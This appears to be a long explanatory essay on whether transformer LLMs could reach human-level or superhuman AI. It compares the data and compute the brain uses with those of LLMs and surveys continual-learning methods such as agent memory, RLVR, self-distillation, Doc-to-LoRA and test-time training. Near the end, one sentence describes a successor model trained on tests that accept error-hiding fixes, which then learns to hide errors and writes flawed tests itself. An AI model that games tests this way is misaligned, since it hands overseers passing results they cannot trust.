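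Byrnes agrees that the brain has many components, but thinks the cortex is the "secret sauce" and that the other useful parts are already known. For example, brains use negative feedback loops and temporal-difference learning (learning by comparing successive predictions of reward), and AI researchers already use both wherever they help. This is a reasonable answer if the cortex is the part that AI lacks.

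One commenter, who had built computer models of the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain that help select actions), suspects instead that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, which is build a large predictive model of the world. He thinks the important differences between people and LLMs come from regions below the cortex, which have no equivalent in an LLM, and that general AI would look like an LLM with some added parts. If he is right, the brain is evidence for the rival view rather than for a new paradigm.

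Another exchange shows how hard it is to assign abilities to brain regions. A commenter claimed that the cortex can't learn a conditioned response, such as blinking at a sound that predicts a puff of air, and that only the cerebellum can. Others objected that this learning also requires the hippocampus and part of the frontal cortex when there is a gap between the sound and the puff, and that conditioned fear depends on the amygdala. Since even simple learning draws on several structures, an algorithm copied from the cortex alone might lack something essential, though it might equally lack only things that software can already do.

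The neuroscientist Beren Millidge doubts that there is much left to find. A commenter quotes him as writing that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex", and adds that neurons can't carry out gradient descent in the usual way, so if the brain used a familiar algorithm, researchers might not recognize it. The commenter also observes that several alternatives to the transformer, including the recurrent designs RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, match it without doing much better, and infers that they share a bottleneck and that most progress comes from scale. Someone replied that the shared bottleneck could be the whole approach they all use. All these networks train by gradient descent, usually on the same kind of text, so the evidence fits both explanations.

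Similar results from similar networks therefore don't show whether the brain does something different. The best evidence that it does is how little data it needs.

### Words, pixels and tokens

Patel assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to some 200 million words by adulthood. The June 2026 critique uses 100 million for a 12-year-old, and that is generous, because a study of young children suggests only a few million words from adults each year. Recent open models have trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. Counting a word as one token, the models have had between 75,000 and 200,000 times as much language as the adult. (The critique calls the child's gap "roughly four orders of magnitude", but its own figures make it more than five.)

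Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. The blog post *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) asked whether a three-year-old's training data is really smaller than that of Llama 65B, an LLM trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates the data from sight. Each optic nerve has about a million fibers, each fiber carries around 10 bits a second, and the second eye adds perhaps 20% because the two eyes see nearly the same scene. The total is 12 million bits a second, which comes to 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or 300 terabytes, over the 200 million seconds a child is awake by age 12. An LLM's corpus of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits once compressed, so the child's eyes deliver about 15 times as much information.

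Patel and Byrnes both reply that people born blind are just as intelligent. Byrnes says the same of people who are both deaf and blind. He thinks, without having checked carefully, that sight and hearing make up more than 99.5% of the data reaching the brain. The remaining half a percent would be about 10<sup>13</sup> bits by the age of 12, less than a tenth of the information in the text corpus. So the amount of sensory data can't be what makes people intelligent. Its quality might still matter, because people choose much of their experience and get feedback on their own mistakes, while an LLM in pretraining is given whatever text comes next.

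Another explanation is size. Larger models learn more from each token, and if a synapse counts as a parameter, the brain is larger than any LLM. The Chinchilla scaling law, from the same work as the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, makes it possible to calculate how much this could help:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L*, *N* and *D* are again the prediction error, the parameters and the training tokens. The other symbols are fitted numbers, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. An infinitely large model has no second term, so it can reach the same error with a larger third term, which means with less data. For a model that originally made the best use of its compute, the saving works out as

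$$\frac{D}{D_{\infty}} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} \approx 8.5$$

where *D*<sub>∞</sub> is the data that the infinite model needs. Patel rounds this to 10 and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. The saving is larger for models that developers deliberately train for longer than the rule recommends. With 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives a factor of about 55. Reusing data can save more, as with q0's factor of 12.9. Multiplying these factors probably counts some of the saving twice, and still gives only 100 to 700, against a gap of at least 75,000.

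The comparison is a little unfair to LLMs. The formula keeps the prediction error fixed, and even the LLMs of 2022 were better than people at predicting the next token. Some of a frontier LLM's trillions of training tokens also went into learning far more than any one person knows. Patel answers that LLMs need a great deal of data even to learn one more skill. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, whereas AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill. A model may also make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single task. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that reinforcement learning on the longest reasoning tasks yields less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens.

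However, an LLM can often use a new notation after one example, or an unfamiliar programming library after reading its documentation once. This in-context learning is fast, but the model doesn't retain what it learned after the context ends.

### Can known methods close the gap?

The 2026 critique argues that no major discovery is missing and that model-based reinforcement learning should close much of the remaining gap. In this method, a system learns to predict the consequences of its actions and then practises on its own predictions. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system of this type, played each of 26 Atari games for the equivalent of two hours. Its median score was 1.29 times the human benchmark, and it beat the benchmark on 15 of the games. It failed completely on others. In *Private Eye*, which requires long exploration to find rare rewards, it scored 100 points, while people scored nearly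 70,000.

Byrnes thinks imagined practice should be included in the count. If AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go system, had learned the rules from 100 real games and simulated the other 39,999,900 internally, he would still want to know about all 40 million. People take in little else while replaying a chess game from memory, so their imagined practice replaces sensory experience rather than adding to it. His objection matters for understanding how brains differ from AI, but a company with plenty of compute and little data could ignore it.

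Driving is a concrete example of the disagreement. A teenager learns to drive in 20 or 30 hours, while Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles under the supervision of its software. The critique replies that the teenager has had nearly two decades of other experience, and that the network in a Tesla has to fit into 16 gigabytes of memory. That is enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, less than a thousandth of the number of synapses in the brain. Byrnes agrees that the teenager's earlier life counts, but asks why, in that case, no developer has given a general learning algorithm 18 years of video, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours at the wheel, when this would be so much easier than what the car companies do. The critique's writer replied that a few ideas are still missing, but gave a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive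 as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, an experiment no one has run.

Another possibility is that brains do something like ordinary deep learning under unusual conditions. *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, a proposal on Gwern Branwen's website, suggests that brains are extremely large networks that learn with very large, noisy updates. Such a network would perform poorly for a long time and memorize little, then arrive at a solution that generalizes very well. If human learning works this way, an AI developer could reproduce it by training a transformer with different settings.

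Byrnes grants that "a huge LLM" is a coherent account of the brain, but he rejects it, arguing that brains keep learning throughout life and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. The critique shows that several causes contribute to the gap, but not that they add up to a factor of 100,000. The brain does learn general skills from far less language than any LLM uses, but it's still unclear whether it does so with a new algorithm or a combination of familiar ones.

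### The compute in a lifetime

The critique also makes the point, more important for premise 1, that most known ways of saving data, like q0's, use extra compute, so the brain could learn from very little data without being efficient in its arithmetic. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith tried to estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to match the brain. One of his methods multiplies 10<sup>14</sup> synapses by about one signal per second through each and 10 operations to imitate the effect of each signal, which gives 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. This is also his median for one type of brain model. Varying the assumptions gives a range from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, and he put the chance that a computer would need more than 10<sup>21</sup> at under 10%.

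The table multiplies each rate by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, which is long enough to produce a trained scientist. It compares the results with the compute used to train GPT-4, for which Byrnes quotes Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

| Brain's rate (FLOP per second) | Total over 10<sup>9</sup> seconds | Compared with GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2,000 times less |
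| 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 20 times less |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 5 times more |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> | 50,000 times more |

By the 6*ND* rule, training the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, took about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 36 lifetimes at Carlsmith's central estimate. Llama 65B took about half a lifetime. So since 2023, developers have been training LLMs with about as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, without producing anything like an adult human. This suggests that their algorithm is worse at something. But the brain demonstrates a compute saving of about twentyfold at Carlsmith's central estimate, and none at the top of his range. The case for a far more efficient algorithm is much stronger for data than for compute.

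The lifetime figure also excludes the computation that produced human culture. Around 100 billion people have lived, and counting 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for each of them would put the compute behind modern science at 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP. This is deliberately high, since most of those people weren't doing research, but a lone brain-like AI with no books would have to repeat some of their work.

### One gaming GPU

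Byrnes guesses that human-level AI at human speed will need about as much hardware as one consumer gaming GPU, for training as well as for running. He also puts the training compute at a thousandth of GPT-4's, which would be 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. He bases the guess on an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, where he assumes that a good program would need no more compute than the brain uses. He lowers Carlsmith's count of signals through synapses to between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup> per second and treats 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second as a very cautious maximum. An RTX 4090, a gaming GPU released in 2022, does 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second.

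At that rate, 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would take one card nearly eight years. But Byrnes expects researchers to use at least ten H100s, a type of data-center GPU. Ten could finish in about three weeks at full speed.

Memory is a harder constraint. If every synapse needs one byte, the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> synapses need 100 terabytes, the memory of more than 4,000 RTX 4090s (24 gigabytes each) or about 700 H200 data-center chips. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that the brain has learned at most 100 billion bits of incompressible information, or one bit for every thousand synapses. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit on one RTX 4090. But this figure only covers storing the information in compressed form, and a program that has to unpack its knowledge to use it would need more memory.

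His estimate of the arithmetic may be too low as well. In 2021, Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, which suggests that a neuron does more than add up its inputs. Byrnes thinks most of that detail is irrelevant to the neuron's function. He says engineers describe a transistor with a 22-parameter physical model, although in a computer it only has to switch on and off.

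The most practical objection is that the brain's algorithm may run poorly on existing chips. A commenter on the hardware post notes that a GPU only reaches its advertised speed when it multiplies large, dense matrices. At any moment most synapses in the brain carry no signal, and a GPU that follows the signals one by one spends most of its time fetching data. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* proposes measuring communication speed directly, by counting how many connections in a large network a computer can follow per second, and notes that earlier estimates of the brain's computing power left communication out.

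The brain's learning rule may also be a poor fit for GPUs. It almost certainly isn't backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, which sends precise error signals backwards through every layer. Researchers have proposed several rules that neurons could plausibly follow, but on current evidence none trains large networks on GPUs as well as backpropagation does. These rules suit slow, noisy cells that can only exchange information locally, and GPUs have none of those limitations.

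*Brain Efficiency*, a long post on the physical limits of computing, distinguishes efficiency in energy, space, speed, circuits and data. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but much of that energy efficiency comes from its cells and would not carry over to a digital chip running the same algorithm. The June 2026 critique concludes that training a general AI would probably take more than 1,000 times the capacity of the best consumer GPU. Byrnes responded that data efficiency was never his main reason for expecting training to need so little compute, and that he relies more on his estimate of how much computing the brain does. That estimate depends on a judgment about which details of neurons matter, which neuroscientists can't yet check.

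### A proof of possibility only

Byrnes says that simple ideas can be very hard to find, in reply to people who think someone would already have found such an algorithm. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, remains unproven despite a long-standing $1 million prize, and its proof might turn out to be elegant. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. Byrnes is right, but his examples also give us less reason to expect the discovery soon. A commenter made a similar point about LLMs, whose core ideas would fit in a 30-page guide but took many years of research to work out.

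Evolution is the only search known to have found the brain's algorithm, and it took an enormous amount of computation. Ajeya Cotra, who used Carlsmith's estimates in her forecasts of AI timelines, put the computation in all nervous systems over evolutionary history at about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>17</sup> times what a human brain does in a lifetime. Researchers can search less blindly, because they can study brains directly and start from networks that already work. But after decades of neuroscience, they still have no agreed account of what the six layers of the cortex compute.

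## How a transformer-based system can learn from its own work

People usually solve a problem faster if they have solved a similar one before. An LLM's weights stay fixed after training, so to improve in the same way it needs either a record of its earlier work stored outside the model or an update to its weights. Researchers have working methods of both kinds, which differ in what they store, how long it lasts and what resources they require.

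Suppose a payroll company gives a coding agent access to its private code on Monday and asks it to fix a mistake in overtime pay. The agent needs 30 steps. It first has to discover that the tests fail unless a local database is running, that one module stores money in cents and another in euros, and which file contains the pay rules. On Friday the company reports a mistake in holiday pay, which depends on the same files. Without memory of Monday's work, the agent would have to discover all of this again.

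### Keeping the history or writing notes

The simplest method is to put the whole record of Monday's work back into the agent's input on Friday and rely on in-context learning. For every token the LLM reads, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and keeps them in the chip's memory for use in processing later tokens. This KV cache normally lasts only as long as the session. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin et al., 2026) found that a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters needed more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory to answer a question about a text of 128,000 tokens. That is nearly 100 kilobytes per token, compared with about four bytes per token to store the text on disk. The answers also became unreliable beyond 8,000 tokens, the longest input the model was built for.

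Notes are much smaller. At the end of Monday's session the agent writes "start the database before running the tests" and "payslips are in cents, invoices in euros" in a file, and on Friday it reads the file first. The file takes a few kilobytes and lasts until somebody deletes it, but anything the agent left out is lost. Mem0, a memory system for LLM agents, instead extracts short statements from each step and later retrieves the ones most relevant to the current step. ACE maintains a playbook of advice and revises it after each task. The coding agents Claude Code (from Anthropic) and Codex (from OpenAI) automatically compress older parts of a long conversation.

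Developers have also used text of this kind, rather than changes to the model's weights, to give public products lasting memory. According to the blog post *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, most chat platforms now keep some written memory of their users.

### How much memory helps

Most benchmarks can't measure learning of this sort, because their tasks are independent and nothing from one helps with the next. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore built six series of related tasks, including database queries, sales forecasts and poker. They ran each system through a series with its memory intact, and again with its memory wiped before every task. The gain is the improvement due to memory, as a share of the room for improvement:

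$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{memory}} - \bar r_{\text{wiped}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{wiped}}}$$

A system that averages 0.40 with its memory wiped and 0.55 with it intact, where 1 is perfect, has a gain of 25%, because memory closes a quarter of the gap between 0.40 and a perfect score. A plain score wouldn't distinguish learning from existing skill, since a strong model can do well throughout without learning anything.

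One series closely resembles the payroll example. The agent tries to fix 19 real bugs, nine from the open-source Python project tablib and then ten from another, tenacity. A fix that passes hidden tests earns 1 − (steps − 1)/40 and a failed one earns nothing, so an agent that remembers where things are should need fewer steps and score higher. The table gives the overall gain with its 95% confidence interval, the points gained on the bug fixes (out of 19), and the cost of one run through all six series.

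| Memory | Model | Overall gain | Points gained on bug fixes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 2.7 | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 0.7 | $39 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 0.9 | $32 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 3.0 | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 0.7 | $18 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 1.6 | $63 |
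| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 0.6 | $14 |

No memory system clearly did better than keeping the full history, and the most expensive one was among the worst. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats the systems designed to manage memory, but that is too strong for Mem0, which matched it on the same model at the same cost.

Mem0's three-point gain on the bug fixes amounts to about six fewer steps per bug, and part of that may be luck. The researchers ran the version with wiped memory only once per system, and the five systems that used GPT-5.4 scored from 8.1 to 10.0 points in that condition. Some of the spread comes from real differences between the systems, but the spread is as large as most of the gains from memory. Four of the twelve combinations they tested did worse with memory than without it.

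The two Python projects are also public, so the models may have been trained on them and had less to learn. The database series is a better stand-in for private code, because the researchers disguised the column names and stored prices in cents for one product group and dollars for the others. Claude Code scored 22.1 out of 40 on that series, compared with 8.2 when its memory was wiped. Memory seems to help most when the information is new to the model.

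Memory can also make an agent perform worse. Sonnet 4.6 won 115 big blinds (the standard betting unit) over 120 hands of poker with its notepad, but 317 with its memory wiped before each hand. In the sales series, an agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame, so it forecast flat sales for five years. After the next round of feedback it switched to 16% annual growth, apparently without taking its earlier correction into account. In the database series, the format changes halfway through, which makes some of what the agent has learned false. The payroll company could cause the same problem by converting everything to cents on Wednesday.

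These series of 12 to 120 tasks are short compared with months of employment, and the models date from late 2025 and early 2026. Other recent benchmarks are narrower. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system picks up skills within an unfamiliar environment, SkillLearnBench tests the reuse of skills from a prepared list, and MemoryBench tests recall of long conversations. Asawa and colleagues have so far tested only text memories, but Asawa announced plans in the conference talk *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026) to add methods that change the weights.

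### Training on the system's own attempts

RLVR stores experience in the weights. To apply it to the payroll code, an engineer would make many copies of the repository from Monday morning, let the agent attempt the overtime bug in each, and check each attempt automatically with the project's tests. The improvement lasts until later training overwrites it, and using it on Friday takes no extra compute. The training takes a lot of compute for how little the agent learns from each attempt.

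Training on one bug would mostly teach the agent to fix that bug. RLVR usually uses thousands of tasks, and one codebase may not supply that many. The standard way to make these tasks is to take past fixes from the project's history and restore the code to its state before each fix. The tests that came with the fix are then used to check the agent's work. Asawa and colleagues took their bugs from a collection made this way. They kept only clearly described problems with moderate-sized fixes from a period of at most a year, which left nine tasks for one project and ten for the other. A large company would have more, but RLVR is better suited to improving an agent's general skill at fixing bugs than to teaching it about one company's code.

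### Catastrophic forgetting

Unlike keeping notes, changing the weights to learn something new can destroy what the network has already learned. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting or catastrophic interference, and have known about it since the early days of neural networks.

A network with two weights can show how learning a new task causes forgetting of an old one. Suppose the output is *ax* + *by*, where *x* and *y* are the inputs and *a* and *b* the weights. Task A requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 0), and training has found *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Task B requires 0 for the input (1, 1), but the network gives 1. Gradient descent on task B lowers both weights equally until *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.5. The network now gets task B right, but it gives 0.5 on task A. Training that alternates between the two tasks finds *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, which satisfy both, so the network forgot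 task A because of the order of training and not because it lacked capacity.

This is why mixing old examples with new ones (replay) works. In one theory, the hippocampus does something similar, storing a memory quickly so that the cortex can learn it gradually among other experiences. For an LLM, replay means keeping a sample of old training data and spending compute to process it again. Other methods protect the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, or add a penalty for drifting from the original model, like the KL term in RLVR. Sparse memory fine-tuning uses a network with a very large number of memory slots and changes only those that the new text activates much more than ordinary text does. With the payroll code, it would change slots that respond to holiday pay and leave alone those that respond to Python in general.

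If task B had used the input (0, 1), training on it would not have changed *a*. Something similar happens in large networks. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites research in which wider networks forgot less, partly because the updates for different tasks overlapped less. Pretraining also reduces forgetting, and does so more in larger models. Models are usually trained in several stages, which would fail if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Some apparent forgetting is also superficial, because the inner layers still carry the old information and retraining the output layers restores the skill.

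A network can also lose plasticity, meaning earlier learning makes it worse at learning later tasks. Ordinary techniques such as weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, reduce this loss considerably.

So forgetting is less of an obstacle for LLMs than research on small networks suggested, but it still happens. The next experiment shows it clearly in a model with 7 billion parameters.

### Moving what was in context into the weights

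An LLM that has a record of Monday's work in its input behaves as if it had learned from that work. Context distillation trains the same LLM to behave that way without the record. One copy of the LLM, the teacher, receives a question and the record. Another copy, the student, receives only the question and learns to match the teacher's predictions.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, have the student write the answer itself. The teacher, which has seen an expert's answer to the same question, then gives its own probabilities for each token the student might have written. Suppose the student begins the holiday-pay task by running the tests. At that point it had given "run the tests" a probability of 90%, while the teacher, with Monday's record in view, gives 80% to "start the database". Training moves the student towards the teacher.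 In symbols, it reduces

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x)\;\|\;\pi(\cdot\,|\,x,c)\big)$$

where *x* is the question and *c* the extra information. (In practice, the researchers got the best results by swapping the two sides.)

Because the student practises on its own answers, it learns to recover from its own mistakes. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of tasks alone and all of them when it was shown an expert's answer. The teacher also stayed fairly close to the original model, with about half the KL divergence of a copy trained in the ordinary way to imitate the experts. Smaller changes generally cause less forgetting.

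One experiment compared four ways of enabling a model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) to answer questions about new facts. The facts came from Wikipedia articles on natural disasters of 2025, which the model had never seen. Some questions were indirect, such as which countries needed international aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model the right article with each question | 91% | 100% |
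| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Imitating written answers | 80% | 80% |
| Predicting the text of the articles | 9% | 7% |

Going by the bottom row, continuing to pretrain the payroll agent on the record of Monday's session would probably teach it very little. It needs to train on questions that make it use the information, and a person or an LLM has to write them.

In another experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model tool use, chemistry and medical reasoning in sequence. Each skill declined as soon as training on the next one began when the model learned by ordinary imitation, but it kept all three when it learned by self-distillation. The researchers say some loss of its older abilities remains.

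Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as imitation and four times as long. It also depends on how well the model learns in context. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than imitation with a 3-billion-parameter model, but about four points better with 7 billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion. No one has shown that this trend continues to the largest models. If it did, models that learn better in context would also learn better when their weights are updated, so the trend is encouraging for the rival view.

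The payroll company's own engineers could provide the expert answers, because every fix they have made is a demonstration. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), the extra information can instead be feedback on an attempt the student has already made. For a coding agent, this could be the error message from a failed test.

### Weight updates on demand

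Distilling one document takes a minute or more, and much longer with many practice questions. Doc-to-LoRA replaces this with a second network that reads the document once and outputs the weight changes directly.

These changes take the form of a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. A LoRA adds to these weights the product of two matrices, one 1,000 × 8 and the other 8 × 1,000, so 16,000 numbers define the whole change. The original weights are kept, so removing the LoRA restores the original model.

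Charakorn and colleagues trained a network of 309 million parameters on about 3.2 million texts to produce LoRAs for a Gemma model. A larger Gemma model wrote ten questions about each web document in the set, and the smaller model answered them with the document in view. The network learned to turn a text into a LoRA that let the smaller model give the same answers without seeing the text. This training happens once, and afterwards the network can produce a LoRA for a new document in less than a second.

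On SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, the model with a LoRA reached about 82% of the score it gets with the passage in its input. In a comparison on 100 passages, it reached 87%, while ordinary distillation with 100 generated questions reached 65% and took more than ten minutes per passage. For an 8,000-token document, the LoRA takes up roughly 5 megabytes and the KV cache about 750 (calculated from the model's dimensions and the memory figure above).

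The method does less well on long documents. On one of three tests, it scored 86% as high as the model does with the document in its context, but on the other two only about half as high. With a different base model, Mistral 7B, a LoRA made from a long document was hardly better than no document. The method can also interfere with unrelated knowledge. When the researchers gave the network an irrelevant book chapter and then asked SQuAD questions without the passages, the score fell from 0.175 to 0.126. They suspect the LoRA leads the model to treat every question as being about the stored text, because all the training questions were.

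On Friday morning, the payroll company could turn the code's documentation and Monday's notes into a LoRA within seconds. It would still be wise to keep the notes, because Charakorn and colleagues tested question answering, while an agent that changes code has to combine stored facts over many steps.

### Layers that update while the model is running

Test-time training removes the separate training step. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use a transformer whose attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens it reads, the model compares its predictions with the text that actually came next and takes one step of gradient descent:

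$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_i(W_{i-1})$$

*W* stands for the weights that can change, ℓ<sub>i</sub> for the average prediction error on the latest 1,000 tokens, and η for the step size. By the end of a 128,000-token text, the model has updated these weights 128 times, and they still hold traces of the early pages long after those pages have left its attention window.

Ordinary pretraining doesn't prepare weights to be updated during use. In a small test, adding the updates to an ordinary model improved it only slightly. Tandon and colleagues therefore trained the starting weights so that the model would predict well after updating, which requires computing how each update depends on those weights. With this change, the small model nearly matched one with full attention. To limit forgetting, they update only the last quarter of the network, and within each block there, only the part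 that processes positions separately. They also keep a fixed copy of that part beside each updated one to hold older knowledge.

At 3 billion parameters, the method predicted text slightly better than a transformer with full attention at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, and ran 2.7 times faster at that length. But Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026), a position paper from a company that hosts AI models, points out that the method is worse at finding one specific detail in a long text, as one would expect when the model compresses what it reads. In the payroll code, it might pick up the general style well but get the name of a setting wrong.

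Google's Titans uses a separate memory network that changes as the model reads. The network stores text more strongly when it is surprising, as measured by the size of the gradient. It carries some of that surprise over to the next tokens and lets old contents fade. *Nested Learning* (2025), also from Google, extends the idea to a series of memories that change at different speeds, so there is no sharp division between the current input and permanent weights. It compares its test model, Hope, with transformers and modern recurrent networks, and discusses how to convert a pretrained model. Baseten objects that the designer has to choose the number of memories and their speeds by hand, with little to justify one choice over another.

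Developers might be able to use such layers without training a new model from scratch. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) adds them to existing models with relatively little further training. For example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on 0.4 billion more tokens, compared with about 15 trillion in its original training.

The main results for test-time training concern memory within one long text. The updates to the model's weights normally disappear when the text ends, and the model starts the next text from its original weights. For an agent to use on Friday what it learned on Monday, somebody would have to save the changed layers and load them again. There is little evidence on how well a model works after weeks of such changes.

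### Records, and weights for each customer

A company that uses agents every day collects a huge record of their work, which it could use to train them. Baseten considers this kind of training essentially solved for narrow tasks such as summarizing documents, where the company can collect examples, retrain the model and check the result. An agent that works like an employee is harder to train because its tasks are too varied to list in advance, so nobody can write a complete set of tests for the updated model. It may also get an important instruction only once. If a manager at a payroll company tells an agent never to edit the tax tables by hand, the record contains one example of a rule that should hold for years.

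Much of the record is also wrong or unclear. It includes failed attempts and fixes that passed the tests but caused trouble later. A user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. Shenfeld and colleagues worked with expert answers and left learning from user conversations to future research.

Facts that change pose another problem. Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning reduces forgetting by weakening updates wherever the training data contradict something the model is confident about. Baseten points out that some of those contradictions are what the model ought to learn. If the payroll company switched to cents on Wednesday, the method would protect a confident belief in the old unit.

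Even with good data, the payroll company's weights shouldn't go to its competitors, so each customer needs a separate version. This makes it harder for a provider to process many customers' requests together, which it normally does by loading one set of weights. The Gemma model in the Doc-to-LoRA tests takes up about 5 gigabytes, so full copies for 10,000 customers would need 50 terabytes. With LoRAs of 5 megabytes each, the total is 50 gigabytes plus one copy of the model. Storage is manageable for small updates, but the provider also has to test every version and be able to undo an update that breaks something. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* suggests that the expense and difficulty of frequent or individual updates often hold back combinations of these methods, rather than a failure of the methods.

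Baseten argues that continual learning gets harder the more a model knows, because each change can disturb more of its existing knowledge. It expects thousands of specialized models to replace the single general one, which would benefit Baseten commercially because it sells the means to run many models. Research on forgetting is also evidence against the argument, since larger pretrained models forget less than small ones. The argument applies best to a model that must learn from everybody at once, and a small update for one customer avoids most of the difficulty.

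### Training a successor

An LLM can also help train the model that replaces it. It writes tasks, a way to grade them and the code for a training run, and the successor learns from the result. The experience stays in the successor's weights as long as that model is in use. This method requires a full training run and usually takes months, so it is much slower than the others, but it can change anything about the model, including its architecture.

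Parts of this process are routine. For Doc-to-LoRA, a Gemma model wrote practice questions that served as training data for another network. Asawa describes a common recipe in which developers train several teacher models by reinforcement learning, then distill them into a single model that learns from the teachers' experience without having made their attempts itself.

The developer can't use the payroll company's code without permission, but an LLM can write thousands of imitation codebases, each with its own strange conventions. The LLM plants a bug in each codebase and writes a test that should fail with the bug and pass without it. Running the test on both versions catches many bad tests before they are used for training. The developer then trains the successor on these codebases through RLVR. This training wouldn't teach the successor about the payroll company's use of cents and euros,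 but it might discover it in 15 steps instead of the 30 its predecessor needed.

Mistakes can also pass from one model to the next. If the tests accept a fix that only hides the error, the successor learns to hide errors, and it may later write tests with the same gap.

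## Whether such learning could take transformers to superintelligence

A learner that is rewarded only for success learns nothing unless it sometimes succeeds. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 20 tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. A network that picks tokens at random would produce that answer about once in 10<sup>100</sup> attempts. If pretraining on text raises the success rate to one in a hundred, a thousand attempts will almost certainly include a correct one, and RLVR can make the steps that led to it more probable. The case for transformers therefore starts with pretraining on text, which gives them a broad range of skills that are good enough for RLVR to improve.

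The next part of the case is that, without a new paradigm, models can use practice to go beyond their human examples and can pool experience across copies. A program can check a proof or time a piece of code without knowing how a person would have written it, so training can reward solutions nobody has thought of. If 10,000 copies of a model each work 2,000 hours in a year, they gather 10,000 working years of experience, and the developer can train a single successor on all of it. Even if the model learns a hundred times less from each hour than a person would, the successor gains the equivalent of a hundred working years.

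The argument is weakest where no automatic check exists. Programs can't grade a business strategy or a theory of history as they can a proof, and superintelligence would have to cover such domains too. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that even automating AI research would not be enough for superintelligence, although many people assume that one would naturally lead to the other. Those who disagree with Reed need to explain where the rewards in these other domains would come from.

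### Rewards from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue that imitating people can't produce superhuman ability in fields such as science, because new theorems and technologies aren't in the existing data. Their main example of learning from experience instead is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated 100 million more by trial and error, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

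Much of what Silver and Sutton want differs from how developers train and use LLMs. A conversation with an LLM is short, and little carries over to the next one. Silver and Sutton want an agent to have one continuous stream of experience that lasts for years, so that it can accept a loss now for a gain much later. They also want it to act through instruments and sensors as well as text.

The biggest difference is in the rewards. When people rate an LLM's cake recipe, they usually judge it before anyone has baked the cake, so the model can't learn a better method that the raters fail to recognize. Silver and Sutton would base the reward on what happens afterwards, such as whether the person who ate the cake liked it. For a goal like "improve my fitness", a second network would combine measurements of heart rate, sleep and steps into one reward, and would adjust how it combines them over time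 based on the user's satisfaction.

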